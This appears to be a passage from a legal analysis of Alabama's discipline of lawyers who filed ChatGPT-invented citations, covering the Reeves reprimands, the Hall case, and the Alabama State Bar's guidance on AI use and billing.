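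Disciplinary cases can also take years. One of the lawyers reprimanded on May 1 had faced a client's complaint since July 2020, though he had delayed the case by not responding to the Bar. The Supreme Court of Alabama's *Jerry M. Blevins v. Alabama State Bar* (2026) concerned a disciplinary file with a 2017 number.

### The reprimand of Matthew Reeves

The closest Alabama precedent is the discipline of Matthew Reeves, who added the five ChatGPT citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. The Alabama State Bar's *Board of Bar Commission Minutes* (2026) for March 6 record that he received the stricter kind of public reprimand, more than seven months after the federal order against him. If Hall's case took as long, counting from the date of the ruling, it would end around December 6, 2026.

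The Commission found that Reeves had violated three rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs. Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court. Rule 8.4 defines misconduct, and the Commission cited its provisions on conduct that harms the administration of justice and conduct that reflects badly on a lawyer's fitness to practice.

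Reeves was also licensed in three other states and had reported the federal order to all of them within two days. Each disciplined him for the same five citations, according to FindLaw's *State of Oklahoma ex rel. Oklahoma Bar Association v. Matthew Brett Reeves*.

| State | Date | Penalty | Rules he broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | November 4, 2025 | Public reprimand | None specified |
| Tennessee | December 15, 2025 | Public censure | Diligence, avoiding delay, misconduct |
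| Alabama | March 6, 2026 | Public reprimand | Competence, candor, misconduct |
| Oklahoma | May 27, 2026 | Public reprimand | Diligence, avoiding delay, candor, misconduct, discrediting the profession |

The states agreed on the penalty but not on what Reeves had done wrong. The Board of Professional Responsibility of the Supreme Court of Tennessee accused him of delaying his client's case (*Madison County (Alabama) Lawyer Censured*, 2025). Alabama did not cite a rule on delay, and Reeves told the Oklahoma justices that the motions had delayed nothing. The four penalties are weaker evidence of a standard punishment than they seem, because the later decisions relied on the earlier ones. Texas based its reprimand on the federal order, and Oklahoma treats another state's discipline as proof of misconduct unless the lawyer can rebut it.

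### Whether an unchecked citation is a knowing falsehood

The finding on candor is the hardest to justify. Manasco thought it unclear whether Rule 3.3 applied to a lawyer who did not know the citations were false, and she noted that the Alabama Supreme Court had never decided the question. The Commission found a violation anyway, and its minutes do not include its reasoning. Reeves did not contest the reprimand in Alabama, so the Alabama justices did not review the finding.

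In Oklahoma, Reeves did argue that he had no actual knowledge of any invented citation. The Oklahoma Supreme Court replied that it can infer knowledge from the circumstances. Reeves was the only lawyer on the case who knew that the citations came from ChatGPT and that nobody had checked them. He also knew that his firm restricted such tools because they can produce errors that look correct. The justices concluded that a lawyer who knowingly uses AI for citations, and knowingly files them unchecked, "has knowingly made a false statement."

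That goes further than the facts the justices relied on. Reeves knew there was a risk, which normally makes someone reckless, and the justices described filing unchecked AI citations as "reckless disregard for the truth." A lawyer who copies a wrong citation from a colleague's old brief also knows he hasn't checked it, but few people would call him a liar. The ruling makes it easier to discipline careless lawyers, but it also blurs the difference between carelessness and deceit.

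The Bar would not need to stretch the rule as far to apply it to Hall's reply brief. Bruce's lawyers had already challenged *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association* and *Ex parte Seabol* when he cited them again, and his apology shows that he had seen at least part of their criticism. He therefore had specific reasons to doubt the citations, beyond general warnings about AI. His opening brief is closer to what Reeves did. The Alabama Supreme Court did not decide what Hall's state of mind was. The Bar would have to examine that to use Rule 3.3, but it could find a lack of competence without settling it.

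Hall's conduct also looks worse than Reeves's overall. Reeves filed his two motions five days apart, before the other side had objected to either, and he asked to file a corrected version. Hall continued after the warning, with many more false authorities. But both men apologized and reported themselves, and Hall paid Bruce's costs before anyone ordered him to. In his favor, Reeves also had more than twenty years without discipline and was developing a program with the opposing lawyers to teach law students about AI. The Bar has to consider any earlier violations by Hall, but McCool does not say whether there are any. A public reprimand would be consistent with the Reeves case, though the reply brief could justify harsher discipline.

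### The Bar's advice to lawyers

The Alabama State Bar has also issued guidance for all other lawyers, *Artificial Intelligence Use*. The guidance is undated, but it cites the ruling against Hall, so the Bar must have finished it after April 24. It is probably the formal opinion on AI that Shaul told the commissioners in March to expect.

The Bar advises lawyers to check every citation from an AI tool in Westlaw, Lexis or a comparable database before filing, and to compare AI summaries of facts with the original documents. It recommends reviewing an AI draft as thoroughly as the first draft of a lawyer fresh out of law school, not just proofreading it. It also suggests having a second lawyer or a senior paralegal read the result. Lawyers should record which tool they used, when they used it, what it produced and how they checked it.

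The Bar compares supervising AI to supervising an assistant who is not a lawyer. The supervising lawyer remains responsible for the work, even if a staff member ran the tool. Firms should have written policies that list approved tools and required checks. Lawyers need to be more cautious with AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little human involvement. They should not let an agent act on a client's case until a person has reviewed what it is about to do.

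No Alabama rule requires lawyers to tell clients every time they use AI. The Bar advises them to consider telling clients when they use AI to draft court documents, when they enter a client's information into it, or when using it changes what they charge. It also advises them to answer honestly if a client asks. Lawyers should also check before each filing whether the court has its own disclosure rule.

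On billing, the Bar gives the example of a brief that would have taken a lawyer four hours to write but that AI drafts in ten minutes. The lawyer may charge for the time spent reviewing and correcting the draft, but not for the four hours. Subscriptions to AI tools normally count as overhead unless the client has agreed to pay for them.

Some of the advice is less useful. The Bar recommends asking an AI tool to identify its sources, but a tool that invents a case can also invent a source for it. The guidance also reprints ten proposed commandments for legal AI agents, including that they "shall not hallucinate." A language model cannot reliably follow that instruction, for the same reasons that it invents cases. The Bar adds that such principles cannot replace a lawyer's oversight.

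The guidance incorrectly gives the docket number of *Ibach v. Stewart* as SC-2024-0678. The number on every page of the court's opinion is SC-2025-0106. The name and date are correct, so a reader can still find the case. The Bar tells lawyers in its checklist to verify every citation, and comparing this one with the first page of the opinion would have exposed the mistake.

### Whether the guidance adds duties

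The Bar says that AI "does not create new ethical duties" and that the old ones apply in a new setting. This is true of the most important duty. Lawyers had to make sure their authorities were real long before ChatGPT, and under Alabama's Rule 25A, a lawyer's signature on a brief already counts as a promise that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry.

The Bar's other recommendations are less clearly required. No general rule requires a log of research tools or a second reader, and a lawyer who works alone may not have anyone to ask. The Bar calls these measures best practices, so ignoring one should not by itself lead to discipline. They could still become duties in practice if the Disciplinary Commission starts to treat them as what a competent lawyer does. The guidance would be clearer if it separated required steps from recommended ones.

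### Less checking for familiar tools

In 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization whose model rules most states have largely adopted, published advice on AI in Formal Opinion 512. The Alabama State Bar relies heavily on this opinion, including its point that submitting unverified AI work can violate the rules on competence and candor.

But the ABA also says that a tool designed for legal work may need less independent verification, particularly if a lawyer's experience with it provides a reasonable basis for trusting the results. Mississippi Bar Opinion 267 makes a similar allowance. Alabama's guidance has no such exception for citations.

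Alabama's approach is safer, because a lawyer's good experience with a tool is weak evidence that its citations are real. Even at the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured, a lawyer who checked all 30 citations in a brief would have a 69% chance of finding no errors. The lawyer might then reasonably start to trust the tool, even though the next brief could contain a false case.

Reeves made a version of this mistake by treating his general familiarity with ChatGPT as evidence that it was reliable. He told the Oklahoma court that ChatGPT had not given him any materially inaccurate information before. According to FindLaw, he had mainly used it for personal matters, such as his diet after surgery, family trips and colleges for his child, and sometimes for background on witnesses. None of this tested whether it could find real cases. His experience would not have met the ABA's standard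 either, because ChatGPT is not a legal product and he had used it for other tasks.

A good reply to this criticism is the ABA's own example of a lawyer who tests a tool on a sample of contracts before using it to summarize many more. If the lawyer had to reread every contract, the tool would be almost useless. The ABA also expects lawyers to review citations and correct errors before they submit anything to a court. On this reading, its allowance would not have helped Hall or Reeves. But a busy lawyer may remember the allowance and forget its limits, so Alabama's simpler rule is better for court filings.

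### New rules or existing duties

Justice Mendheim suggested that Alabama consider amending its rules of civil and criminal procedure to address sanctions for misusing AI. McCool agreed in his special concurrence, which Chief Justice Stewart joined, and wrote that the problem deserved attention from the court and its standing rules committees. None of the three proposed limiting lawyers' use of AI. McCool blamed the false citations on lawyers who do not check their work and said AI could be "a tool for great good" in the profession.

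It is unclear whether the committees have taken up the suggestion. Shaul told the commissioners on May 1 that a group formed after a summit on discipline would meet ten days later to consider rule changes, but the Alabama State Bar's minutes do not show whether AI was on the group's agenda.

Existing duties apply whatever caused the error, which is a major advantage over special AI rules. An invented quotation wastes the same amount of an opponent's time whether a chatbot or a lawyer made it up. Under a rule that covered only AI, a court would first have to establish how the lawyer had produced the false citation, and lawyers would have another reason to hide their use of AI. The Bar was able to reprimand Reeves, and the court to sanction Hall, without an AI rule.

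Rules requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, which some courts have adopted, would probably do little to prevent cases like Hall's. A lawyer who wrongly believes the citations are real can truthfully disclose using AI and still file them. As AI becomes part of ordinary research databases and word processors, most filings may carry the same notice, in which case it would give judges no useful warning. A certificate that someone has read each cited case would be more useful, since it would at least remind the lawyer to check.

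New rules could help most by specifying what happens after someone finds a false citation. Alabama's rules already made clear that Hall should not have filed his briefs. They were much less clear about whether the court could collect double costs for itself, how long it could require a co-signer, and whether the clients should get a chance to file corrected briefs. If the court wrote the answers into its rules, lawyers and clients could read them in advance. The new rules could apply to any filing that cites a nonexistent case or attributes invented words to a real one, without mentioning AI.

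A court rule would also cover people without lawyers, whom the Bar cannot discipline and who account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database. In Oklahoma, for example, a 2026 order on generative AI makes everyone who files a document in the state's courts, lawyer or not, responsible for its accuracy.

### Could avoiding AI become incompetence?

Justice Cook raised the opposite concern in a footnote, where he suggested that someone could one day argue that lawyers who do not use AI, with proper safeguards, show "a lack of competence" under Rule 1.1. He did not endorse the argument or predict when it might apply, and he added that lawyers would always be responsible for verifying the cases they cite. The Bar goes a little further in its guidance, predicting that AI will become part of basic competence as more law schools require courses on it.

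The Vals AI comparison provides some evidence for Cook's argument, since the AI products scored higher on legal research questions than lawyers who could not use generative AI. But Rule 1.1 requires adequate knowledge and preparation, and a lawyer who finds the right cases without AI has met that requirement. Cook's argument would be convincing only if lawyers without AI regularly missed important authorities that AI would have found, and answers to test questions do not establish that.

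Clients are likely to question the bill of a lawyer who works without AI long before a disciplinary board finds a lawyer incompetent for doing so. In the Bar's example, a lawyer who drafts a brief with AI can charge for ten minutes plus the time spent reviewing it, while one who writes it by hand can honestly charge for four hours. Lawyers' fees must be reasonable as well as honest, and the Bar does not discuss whether the four-hour bill would still be reasonable.
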